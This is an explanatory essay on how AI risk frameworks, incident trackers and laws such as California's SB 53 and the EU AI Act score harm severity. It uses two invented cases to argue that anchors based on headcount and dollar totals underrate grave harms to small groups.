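# Rating severe harms to small groups in AI risk frameworks

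## What does a severity rating measure?

An AI risk framework is a procedure for deciding which harms from artificial intelligence need attention first. Regulators, standards bodies, companies and research groups publish them. In most, an assessor lists the harms a system could cause, gives each a score or level, and sorts the list. The harms at the top get funding and testing, and sometimes lead to a halt in deployment.

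In many frameworks, the severity score rises with the number of people hurt, so a harm that ruins a few dozen lives can rank below one that briefly annoys several million people. Some people find that ordering plainly wrong and others defend it, but it is hard to debate the moral question without knowing what the score measures. A single severity score often measures several things at once.

### How an assessor arrives at a rating

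Risk, in the usual official definitions, has two parts. In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions the European Commission publishes as *Article 3*, it means the probability of a harm combined with how severe that harm is. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The international standard ISO 31000, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), is more abstract: risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which people usually express through sources, events, consequences and likelihoods. ISO wrote the standard for risks that organisations face. A harm to outsiders therefore matters under it only so far as it touches the organisation's own objectives. (NIST and ISO are both revising these texts.)

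None of the three definitions specifies whether "severity", "magnitude" or "consequences" should include the number of victims, so whoever writes the scale has to decide.

Each level on a severity scale of, say, 1 to 5 has a severity anchor, a written description or number that defines it. Without anchors, two assessors could both write "4" and mean quite different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts between 1 and 99 casualties at level 3 of 5, "Substantial". Anchors like this make the number of people harmed part of the level's definition.

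The assessor then needs a combining rule, a formula or procedure for turning the separate inputs into one overall rating. A popular one is the risk matrix, which Cox (2008) describes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* as a table that maps frequency and severity ratings to priority levels. The assessor finds the row for frequency and the column for severity, and reads the priority level from the cell where they meet.

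The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates national emergencies on five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. A future pandemic is rated impact 5 and likelihood 4, which means a 5 to 25% chance within five years. The impact level reflects the worst consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The levels have thresholds for deaths, casualties and financial cost. "Moderate" covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. For an earlier edition, ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions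 of pounds in damage.

Levels like these form an ordinal scale, meaning they are ranked but not evenly spaced. Likelihood level 2 in the British matrix starts at 0.2% and level 4 starts at 5%, so a risk at the bottom of level 4 is 25 times as likely as one at the bottom of level 2, not twice as likely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) draws on the psychologist S. S. Stevens to explain which arithmetic each kind of scale permits. Ordinal levels, such as school grades or places in a race, permit only ranking. Adding and subtracting require an interval scale, such as temperature. Multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, such as weight or probability.

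Assessors multiply impact and likelihood levels even though the levels are ordinal. Professional Security, a trade magazine, used two entries from the British risk register as an example. A failure of the national electricity transmission system has impact 5 and likelihood 3, and a disaster response in the Overseas Territories has impact 3 and likelihood 5. Both products are 15, but that is no evidence that the two risks are equally serious.

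Coarse levels can also reverse a ranking. Krisper retells an example from Cox that uses a US military matrix. One hazard spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as a negligible spill and ten pounds as a marginal or even critical one, so the first hazard is rated "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix underrates the many small losses here because the top frequency band has no upper limit. Where severity anchors include headcounts, the opposite can happen, and a few large losses can be underrated.

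Krisper would replace risk matrices with quantitative estimates, while Cox wants assessors to use matrices cautiously and explain the judgments built into them. Better arithmetic would help, but assessors would still have to decide what to count. Total dollars lost, for example, is a valid ratio scale, but it doesn't show how the loss is distributed among the people who bear it.

### Four inputs under one word

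Practitioners have many names for the harm component of a risk. Krisper's list includes impact, severity, loss, magnitude, effect, threat and consequence. Any of these words can refer to at least four different facts.

Per-person severity is how badly the harm hurts one affected person, regardless of how many others it affects. Number affected is how many people suffer the harm. Irreversibility is how hard it would be to restore the victims to their previous condition. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. It is a component of risk separate from severity, but it tends to influence severity labels too.

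Some assessors keep these inputs apart. Microsoft's harms-modelling template, a worksheet for product teams, has separate columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges separately score each imagined scenario from 1 to 5 on how intense the harm would be if it occurred, how many people it could affect, and how plausible it is. The European Parliament's negotiating draft of the AI Act, in the copy at Digital Policy Alert, defined a "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, together with its ability to affect an individual, many persons or a particular group. Article 3 of the final law has only the two-part definition of risk.

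Microsoft's severity classification for security flaws in AI systems combines the damage a flaw could cause with the likelihood of that damage, because it considers how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. An attack that steals another user's data rates "Critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click on something first. The damage is the same in both cases, but the second attack is less likely to succeed.

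*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) multiplies frequency, severity and observability into a score between 1 and 64, and defines severity as duration plus speed of onset. The formula doesn't include how badly each person is harmed or how many people are affected, so a permanent and instantaneous loss gets the highest severity score whether the loss is a home or a photo album, and whether it affects one person or a million. Faults that are harder to detect do get a higher overall score.

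A single likelihood can't fully describe a risk that could turn out mild or terrible. To account for this, the research group MIT FutureTech asked experts to spread 100 points over five severity levels for each of 24 AI risks. This gives each risk a separate likelihood at each level of harm, whereas a risk matrix would put it in a single cell.

Mixing severity with headcount distorts a rating most when an assessor combines a severity level that already includes the number of victims with a separate input for that number. The assessor then counts the same people twice, which inflates the rating.

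### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated depth of harm from breadth unusually clearly, though his purpose was to identify risks that threaten humanity's whole future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) described a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each individual in the group would suffer) and its probability. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) renamed intensity "severity" and presented a larger grid.

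Scope runs up the side of this grid in five steps: personal, local, global, trans-generational and pan-generational. "Local" covers a distinct group of people as well as a region. Severity runs along the bottom in three steps. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. An endurable one is significant but does not completely ruin the quality of life. A crushing one brings death, or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. These are Bostrom's examples for the two lowest rows:

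| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The grid sorts harms by what happens to each person (columns) and how many people it happens to (rows). A fatal car crash and a genocide are in the same column because both kill people, but the genocide is in a higher row because it kills many more.

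Bostrom holds that, at equal probability, risks grow more serious towards the upper right of his grid, where he puts existential risk. That rule ranks only some pairs of risks. It doesn't settle whether genocide, which is local and crushing, is more serious than a thinning of the ozone layer, which is global but endurable. To rank those two, an assessor needs a way to weigh the depth of a harm against its breadth. Bostrom's background assumption, which he adopts as a simplification, is that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use the grid.

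Whether a harm looks irreversible depends on whose recovery the assessor considers. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be "endurable" for humanity, as Bostrom's 2002 paper uses the term, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that the same event could be "terminal," which he later called "crushing," for persecuted ethnic groups.

Writers on AI have adopted the grid but have not always kept its axes separate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reprints the grid, but its own severity scale runs from "individual and local" harms to catastrophic ones, which reach roughly 10% of the world's population, and then to existential ones. The levels depend on how many people are affected and whether civilisation can recover. Taken literally, the scale has no place for the genocide of a small people except the lowest level, alongside biased hiring and leaked personal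 data, though Grey and Segerie surely do not mean that these harms are equally bad.

Such slips are easy to make because different sources use the same words differently. "Scale" is the most confusing. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, which companies use to report on human rights, uses "scale" for the gravity of an impact and "scope" for the number of people affected, while most AI frameworks use "scale" for the number of people. "Magnitude" is almost as confusing, because NIST defines it as the degree of harm, but the judges of the policy scenarios take it to mean the number of people.

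| Source | Word for per-person severity | Word for number affected |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework | Scale | Scope |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Intensity | Scope |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Severity | Scope |
| Microsoft, harms-modelling template | Severity | Scale |
| *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* | Severity | Magnitude |

### Localised harm and hidden harm

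A localised harm stays within a small group, place or community. A hidden harm is already happening but does not show in averages, tests or incident reports. A harm can be either one without the other, but people confuse the two because small groups often go unnoticed. The crash of a single driverless car on a busy street is localised but easy to see. A slow leak of personal data from millions of accounts may stay hidden for years, though it is not localised. A speech-recognition service that has high average accuracy but fails speakers of one rare dialect causes harm that is both localised and hidden.

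Nor does "localised" mean minor. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists "systemic or localized" and "high- or low-impact" as separate properties of a risk, which leaves room for a localised risk with a high impact. (In the NVIDIA scheme "localized" describes how predictable a fault is, and has nothing to do with small groups.)

A harm can stay hidden because it falls on people who never use the system, and NIST warns that the communities an AI system harms are not always its direct users. A harm can also be missing from the records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported incidents on a scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. The Negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated, so that rating can mean either that nobody was hurt or that nobody reported the harm.

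### Two cases

Two invented cases make it possible to compare one framework with another. They are equally likely, so likelihood cannot decide between them.

In Case A, a public agency uses a model to detect welfare fraud. The model wrongly cuts off 60 families (240 people), all of them from one language minority. They lose their homes and a total of $900,000, but nobody dies.

In Case B, a faulty shopping assistant costs 2 million people $5 each, or $10 million in all.

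Case B involves more than 8,000 times as many people as Case A and about eleven times as much money. The money lost in Case A comes to $3,750 a person, 750 times each shopper's loss, and people lost their homes as well. A refund would undo nearly all of the harm in Case B, but repaying the $900,000 in Case A would not by itself give anyone their home back. Case A is localised, unlike Case B. Either could be hidden, because the agency's files might show only 60 closed fraud cases and few shoppers look for a missing $5.

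## How do current AI severity scales rate a grave harm to a few people?

Several published scales have anchors detailed enough to rate the evicted families of Case A against the shoppers of Case B. The most detailed are based on a 2023 list of harm categories from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Simon Mylius turned the list into a severity scale, which MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses and which was adapted again for the 2026 survey of 272 experts. CSET had planned to record separately how bad a harm is and how far it spreads, but by 2026 a single level covered both.

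### From harm categories to severity levels

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines what counts as an AI harm but does not rate its severity. An AI harm occurs when a person, group or thing suffers harm, or plausibly could have, as a direct consequence of an AI system's behavior. The framework divides harms into tangible ones, which an outsider can observe and verify (injury, financial loss, damaged property), and intangible ones, such as biased treatment, lost privacy and violated rights. The number of victims does not affect whether something counts as a harm. When CSET applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, one person's scraped skin counted as a tangible harm.

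One of Hoffmann and Frase's examples is a larger version of Case A. The Dutch Tax Authority used a risk-prediction system to find fraud in child care benefits, and it wrongly accused thousands of families. Their payments stopped, and thousands fell into debt. Because the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, it accused immigrant families disproportionately. Hoffmann and Frase count two harms, a tangible financial loss and an intangible difference in treatment. An analyst could classify Case A the same way, but would have no way to tell whether it was worse than Case B.

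Hoffmann and Frase left that to later versions, which were to add two dimensions, severity and spread. Severity would distinguish consequential effects from minor ones, and spread would describe how far an incident reaches, from only people nearby to every user of a social network. An analyst could combine the two to estimate total impact while keeping a record of each. These dimensions are close to per-person severity and number affected.

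The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page preserves an older CSET scheme that rated overall harm on a single five-level scale, from "Negligible" to "Critical". An incident that killed or gravely injured "a small number of humans", or nearly did, was "Severe", the fourth level. The fifth level was for incidents that killed many people. Grave physical harm was therefore guaranteed a minimum rating, however few people suffered it. Financial harms and harms to civil liberties had no such minimum, and were rated "Severe" only if they caused significant disruption across at least a region.

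Case A would be "Moderate" on this scale, the third level, because it materially affected people's finances and civil liberties but did not kill or injure anyone. Case B fits "Negligible", which covers a "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied", though an assessor who looked at the $10 million total might argue for "Moderate". Case A therefore ranks at least as high as Case B and probably two levels higher. In practice, CSET's annotators rated at least one fatal incident below the floor. Of the 100 incidents they rated, eight involved a loss of life, but at most seven can have received one of the top two levels.

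*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) adapts CSET's categories for rating by a language model, because there may soon be more incident reports than people can read. The model first summarises an incident and lists the harms. It then rates each harm in a separate step, using only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The scale has ten categories with what Mylius calls "quantifiable criteria". Its levels are meant for comparing harms within one category, and Mylius does not claim that a given level of privacy harm is as bad as the same level of financial loss.

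The MIT tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has grown from ten categories to 13, each with five levels. The new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm matters for Case A because the distress of losing a home previously had no category of its own. The tracker rates incidents individually, so it misses harms that build up over many incidents, such as job losses from automation.

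### The 2026 anchors, column by column

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers adapted the work of CSET and Mylius into a grid of ten harm areas and five levels. These are the anchors for the five areas that matter most to small groups, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
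| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor inconveniences | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
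| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations to near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, up to a catastrophe for millions across continents | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression at global scale |

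The physical column treats death and injury very differently. Level 2 covers any number of severe injuries without a death, so an accident that blinds one person and one that blinds 5,000 both fit it. A single death moves the rating to level 3. ("Casualties" usually includes the injured, and an assessor who read it that way could also put one blinded person at level 3, so the two levels would overlap.) Level 4 covers 100 to a million deaths.

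The rights column has no level for grave harms to a few people. Level 1 is for minor inconveniences, and level 2 starts at thousands of victims. If 30 innocent people went to prison because of a faulty face-recognition system, the harm would be far too grave for level 1 but would affect far too few people for level 2, so an assessor would have to ignore either its gravity or the number of victims.

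In the privacy column, a breach that exposes up to 1,000 people is level 2 whatever the data reveal. A leak of 50 home addresses of people hiding from violent former partners therefore gets the same level as a leak of 1,000 shoppers' names and birthdays. The address leak could reach level 3 only if somebody died and the assessor moved to the physical column. The toxic content column, not shown above, also refers to thousands of people at levels 2 and 3.

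The other six columns contain no headcount. Financial loss and property damage depend on total dollars, which tend to rise with the number of victims. Infrastructure damage depends mostly on the area that loses service, and environmental damage on how much of an ecosystem suffers. The columns for democratic norms and differential treatment describe how deeply institutions are damaged. A localised harm has the best chance of a high rating under differential treatment, where apartheid-like conditions for a small minority could reach level 4 and only level 5 requires global scale.

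The grid barely accounts for whether victims can recover. Its environmental column separates reversible from irreversible damage, but its financial column does not, so a loss that a refund would fix counts the same as an equal loss that led to an eviction.

### Rating the two cases

Where several types of harm were possible, MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level in any column. Applied to the two cases, the anchors and that rule give these results:

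| Harm area | Case A: 60 evicted families | Case B: 2 million shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 | 1 |
| Financial loss | 2 | 3 |
| Human and civil rights | Between 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 |
| Differential treatment | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Highest level | 2 or 3 | 3 |

The financial column assigns a level based on the total loss. In Case A, the families lost $900,000, which falls in the level 2 range of $10,000 to $1 million. In Case B, the shoppers lost $10 million, which falls in the level 3 range of $1 million to $100 million. Neither level reflects how much more each person in Case A lost.

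Case A falls into a gap in the rights column. Being cut off from welfare on a false accusation of fraud is a serious restriction, but it happened to 240 people and the anchor refers to thousands. Most assessors would probably round up to level 2. The column for differential treatment leaves more room for interpretation. All 60 families belonged to one language minority, which looks like "clear" discrimination and so at least level 2.

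A cautious assessor who stops there rates the evictions in Case A an overall 2 ("Minor") and the $5 losses in Case B an overall 3 ("Substantial").

An assessor with some sympathy for the families has several ways to reach level 3. The simplest is to call the discrimination institutionalised, because a public agency did it through an official system. The assessor could also look for further losses. Case A is $100,000 short of the next financial level, or about $1,700 a family, and the cost of temporary housing might make up the difference. Seven more families with the same losses would also be enough. If one of the 240 people died because of the eviction, the physical column would give level 3.

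These moves put Case A level with Case B, not above it. To rank higher on physical harm alone, Case A would need at least 100 deaths among its 240 people. With 99 deaths, it would still get the same rating as a $5 loss to each of 2 million shoppers. The alternative would be to argue that the agency's conduct amounted to systemic oppression, but one batch of 60 wrong decisions does not support that claim.

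The result also depends on what the assessor treats as one incident. The families in Case A lost an average of $15,000 each, which is level 2 on its own. Each shopper in Case B lost $5, which is level 1. If an incident database recorded each family and each shopper separately, every report from Case A would rank above every report from Case B. Grouping the reports by case raises Case B to level 3 and leaves Case A at level 2.

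Another problem with taking the highest column is that several middling ratings never add up to a high one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which tests rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Their framework checks whether a harm has reached level 4 on a five-level scale. Two of their ten test incidents were a flood of non-consensual deepfake images, about 6,700 an hour at its peak, and psychological harm to people who use chatbots. Both scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did not match any of the anchors.

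Those two incidents affected large populations, so their ratings were not lowered by a small number of victims. The rating for the families in Case A is lowered both by unlisted kinds of harm, as in those incidents, and by the small number of people affected. Adding up levels across categories could help them, but it would risk error wherever the categories overlap. Assessors also can't easily give extra weight to people who were already badly off. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, write that no practical mechanism yet exists for adjusting severity when an incident affects vulnerable populations, although regulators and developers agree that such groups need more protection.

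### What the experts were rating

The researchers built their anchors to compare 24 kinds of AI risk across the world, not to rate single incidents. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

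For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over the five levels twice. They first assumed "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards over the next five years. They then assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. After each round, they could read the other experts' anonymised reasons and revise their own numbers.

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

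| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order within this group means little because the averages differ by at most 0.05, and an average of ordinal levels is only a rough guide. The percentages are more informative. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power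 all stayed above 10%.

These percentages may be too high. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale.

Unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups were both among the 24 risks, so both kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. That figure is for a worldwide disaster, such as systemic oppression at global scale, so it is almost no help in estimating how often something like Case A will happen. Because the points had to add up to 100, an expert who was certain that hundreds of agencies would wrongly evict people, but who also expected larger harms from the same risk, would have put the points on the larger harms. The data would then not show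 that the expert was certain about the evictions.

The experts' written comments include details missing from the numbers. One expert described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The expert estimated that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. On the anchors, 40 such deaths in one year are level 3, while 40 a year for five years total 200, which is level 4. The same expert expected companies to lose money from systems that work badly for some groups, perhaps over $100 million across the world economy. That loss is also level 4, the same rating as the 200 deaths.

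Another expert, writing about discrimination, argued almost entirely in terms of deaths and dollars. This expert thought mitigation could not keep deaths below 100 over five years and would struggle to keep the cost under $20 billion a year. The researchers warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. A third expert expected communities that speak low-resource languages (languages with little digital text for training AI) to suffer disproportionately severe effects. The severity question could not record this because it collected one distribution for the whole world. The separate question about who is vulnerable put everyone indirectly affected by AI into a single group called "affected stakeholders".

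The survey also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, without using the severity anchors. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have picked prominent risks outside their own fields, or that they may care about things the severity anchors do not fully capture.

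Total deaths and total losses are sensible measures for deciding which worldwide risks deserve money and attention, and a pandemic-sized harm should rank above a local one. But the anchors cause problems when an agency or company uses them to rate its own incidents. Most harms a single welfare office could cause would fall in the bottom three levels, along with many trivial errors.

### Two other designs

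The Australian government's *Risk consequence guidance table*, which officials use to pick a consequence level for an AI system, describes its levels instead of setting thresholds. It has five levels, from "Insignificant" to "Severe", and eight rows, one for each type of risk. In the row for unfair discrimination, cases "affecting a small number of individuals" are "Minor", the second-lowest level. "Moderate" discrimination does noticeable harm to certain people or groups, and "Major" discrimination does major, tangible harm to individuals and to multiple communities. The phrase "severe harm" appears in this row only at the top level, where the harm also reaches "a broad spectrum of the population".

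Each description combines several facts, and Case A fits parts of different levels. Its headcount fits "Minor", but that level also describes an impact kept small by corrective measures, and 60 families lost their homes. Its gravity fits "Major", but that level describes harm to more than one community. A reasonable assessor might settle on "Moderate". The row for general harm supports a higher rating for Case A, because its "Major" level covers "potentially lasting damage" and doesn't mention the number of communities. Case B would be "Minor" or "Moderate" in the same row, since the $5 loss is slight but very widespread.

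Case A could therefore rate higher than Case B on the Australian table, which is impossible under the 2026 anchors, but the result depends more on who does the rating. The table also has a row for the government's own reputation, in which high-profile negative news stories count as "Major". If journalists found the 60 families, a rater could give the damage to the government's image a higher level than the discrimination itself.

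By contrast, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more quantitative method, borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the chains of events that could lead from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each chain. Because advanced AI has too short a history for precise estimates, they recommend coarse bands for both, such as orders of magnitude, where each band starts at ten times the value of the one below.

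Bands of that width would be much finer than the 2026 anchors. For deaths, they would separate an incident that killed 5 people from one that killed 60. The 2026 anchors put both at level 3, which spans two orders of magnitude, and level 4 spans four. Finer bands would stop some grave local harms from sharing a level with much smaller ones. Cases A and B would keep their order on financial loss, because $10 million would still fall in a higher band than $900,000. Wisakanto and colleagues are mainly concerned with how AI could harm society as a whole, for which totals are the natural unit.

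### Why designers count people and dollars

These scales use totals mainly to keep ratings consistent. Hoffmann and Frase found that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones, and that death was the harm they identified most consistently. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call that a disappointment and others would call it emotional distress, whereas deaths and financial losses leave less room for such disagreement. An earlier version of the tracker's taxonomy page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative gives the same reason, that quantifiable criteria "support objective assessment". In Mylius's spot checks, the model and human raters also differed more often in the categories that rely on description.

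The second reason is to compare different kinds of harm. For the expert survey, the researchers wanted one scale for physical, financial, psychological and societal harms that was concrete enough for experts to use consistently and simple enough not to wear them out. Six experts tested a draft while thinking aloud and objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The change left no level for a $50 billion loss, but they judged that a sixth level would burden the experts too much for the precision it added.

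The scale probably does not make different kinds of harm comparable. Putting deaths and dollars at the same level implies a rate of exchange between them. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million a death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 a death. The implied value of a life, which nobody chose, falls by 90% from one level to the next, and with the original $10 billion threshold it would have fallen by 99%. The researchers acknowledge that anchors at the same level may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. Mylius avoided the problem by comparing harms only within a category, but the instruction to take the highest level across columns reintroduces it.

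The argument from consistency is stronger, but it supports any numerical anchor, not only totals. An anchor could give the loss per person or as a share of household income, and two assessors would agree on it about as easily as on a total. They would need to know how many people shared the loss, though, and incident reports vary considerably in detail.

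## Should catastrophic-risk thresholds leave localised harms out?

A severity scale gives every harm some rating, even if the rating is too low. The newest laws on advanced AI, and the safety frameworks of the companies that build it, use thresholds instead. Under those rules, only a risk above the threshold creates duties, such as testing a model, publishing an assessment or halting development, so a localised harm that falls below it may get no rating.

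### Where the thresholds are

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

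The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The figure of 50 was chosen during drafting. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The final law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should apply to, but that review does not cover the casualty figure.

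An amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the state's original harm definition with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

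OpenAI has two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further, covers "severe harm". This is harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the new laws, refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. It doesn't mention serious injuries, though it gives its figures only as examples of what the definition includes. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Even 2,000 deaths, the least that "thousands" could mean, is 40 times the Californian figure.

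The higher threshold may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. Two weeks later the company was still applying the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first model to reach the framework's top level for cybersecurity.

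The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty figure. Article 3(65), on the European Commission's page of definitions, ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the number of users the models reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the companies that build on a model and their customers). The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, singles out four domains, and discrimination is not among them. Gomez and colleagues list the four as weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

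| Rule | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Frontier model, single incident, listed conduct |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Four other criteria, including that the harm was not possible without frontier AI |
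| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property | Single incident |
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | General-purpose model, significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale |

Like the anchors in the 2026 expert survey, these figures imply a dollar value for each person harmed. California's is about $20 million for each death or serious injury, and OpenAI's is about $100 million a person, on the lowest reading of both its figures. Both are far higher than the $1 million a death at level 4 of the survey. Even so, California's threshold would cover an autonomous model that stole $6 from each of 200 million people, but not one that killed exactly 50 people.

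### Definitions that one victim can meet

The AI Act also defines a "serious incident", which can involve a single victim. DLA Piper (2025) quotes Article 3(49), which includes any incident or malfunction that causes, even indirectly, "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The definition also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

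The part about fundamental rights matters most for Case A, in which a welfare agency's model wrongly cut off 60 families who then lost their homes. Its wording sets no minimum number of victims, but in September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance under which a breach must significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Case A resembles one of the guidance's examples, a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods, because all the families belonged to one language minority. But 240 people may not count as a large scale. The eviction of 60 families might therefore not be a serious incident under the draft guidance, even though one person's serious injury would be.

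Indirect harm also counts. In the same guidance's example, a system misreads a medical test and leads a doctor to harm a patient. If one of the evicted parents became seriously ill from losing the home, Case A might qualify because of that one person's illness, however an assessor judged the scale of the discrimination.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a similar vocabulary in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). A "serious AI incident" includes the death of one person, serious harm to one person's health, or a serious violation of human rights, at any scale. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

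The OECD defines a disaster relative to the community affected and expressly allows the effects to be localised. The same number of evictions could therefore be a disaster for a village but routine for a large city's housing office. If the 60 families in Case A were most of the speakers of their language in one town, an assessor could argue that their community had suffered a disaster, which a fixed headcount would not allow for. However, the OECD's terms exist so that countries can compare their records, and they impose no duties.

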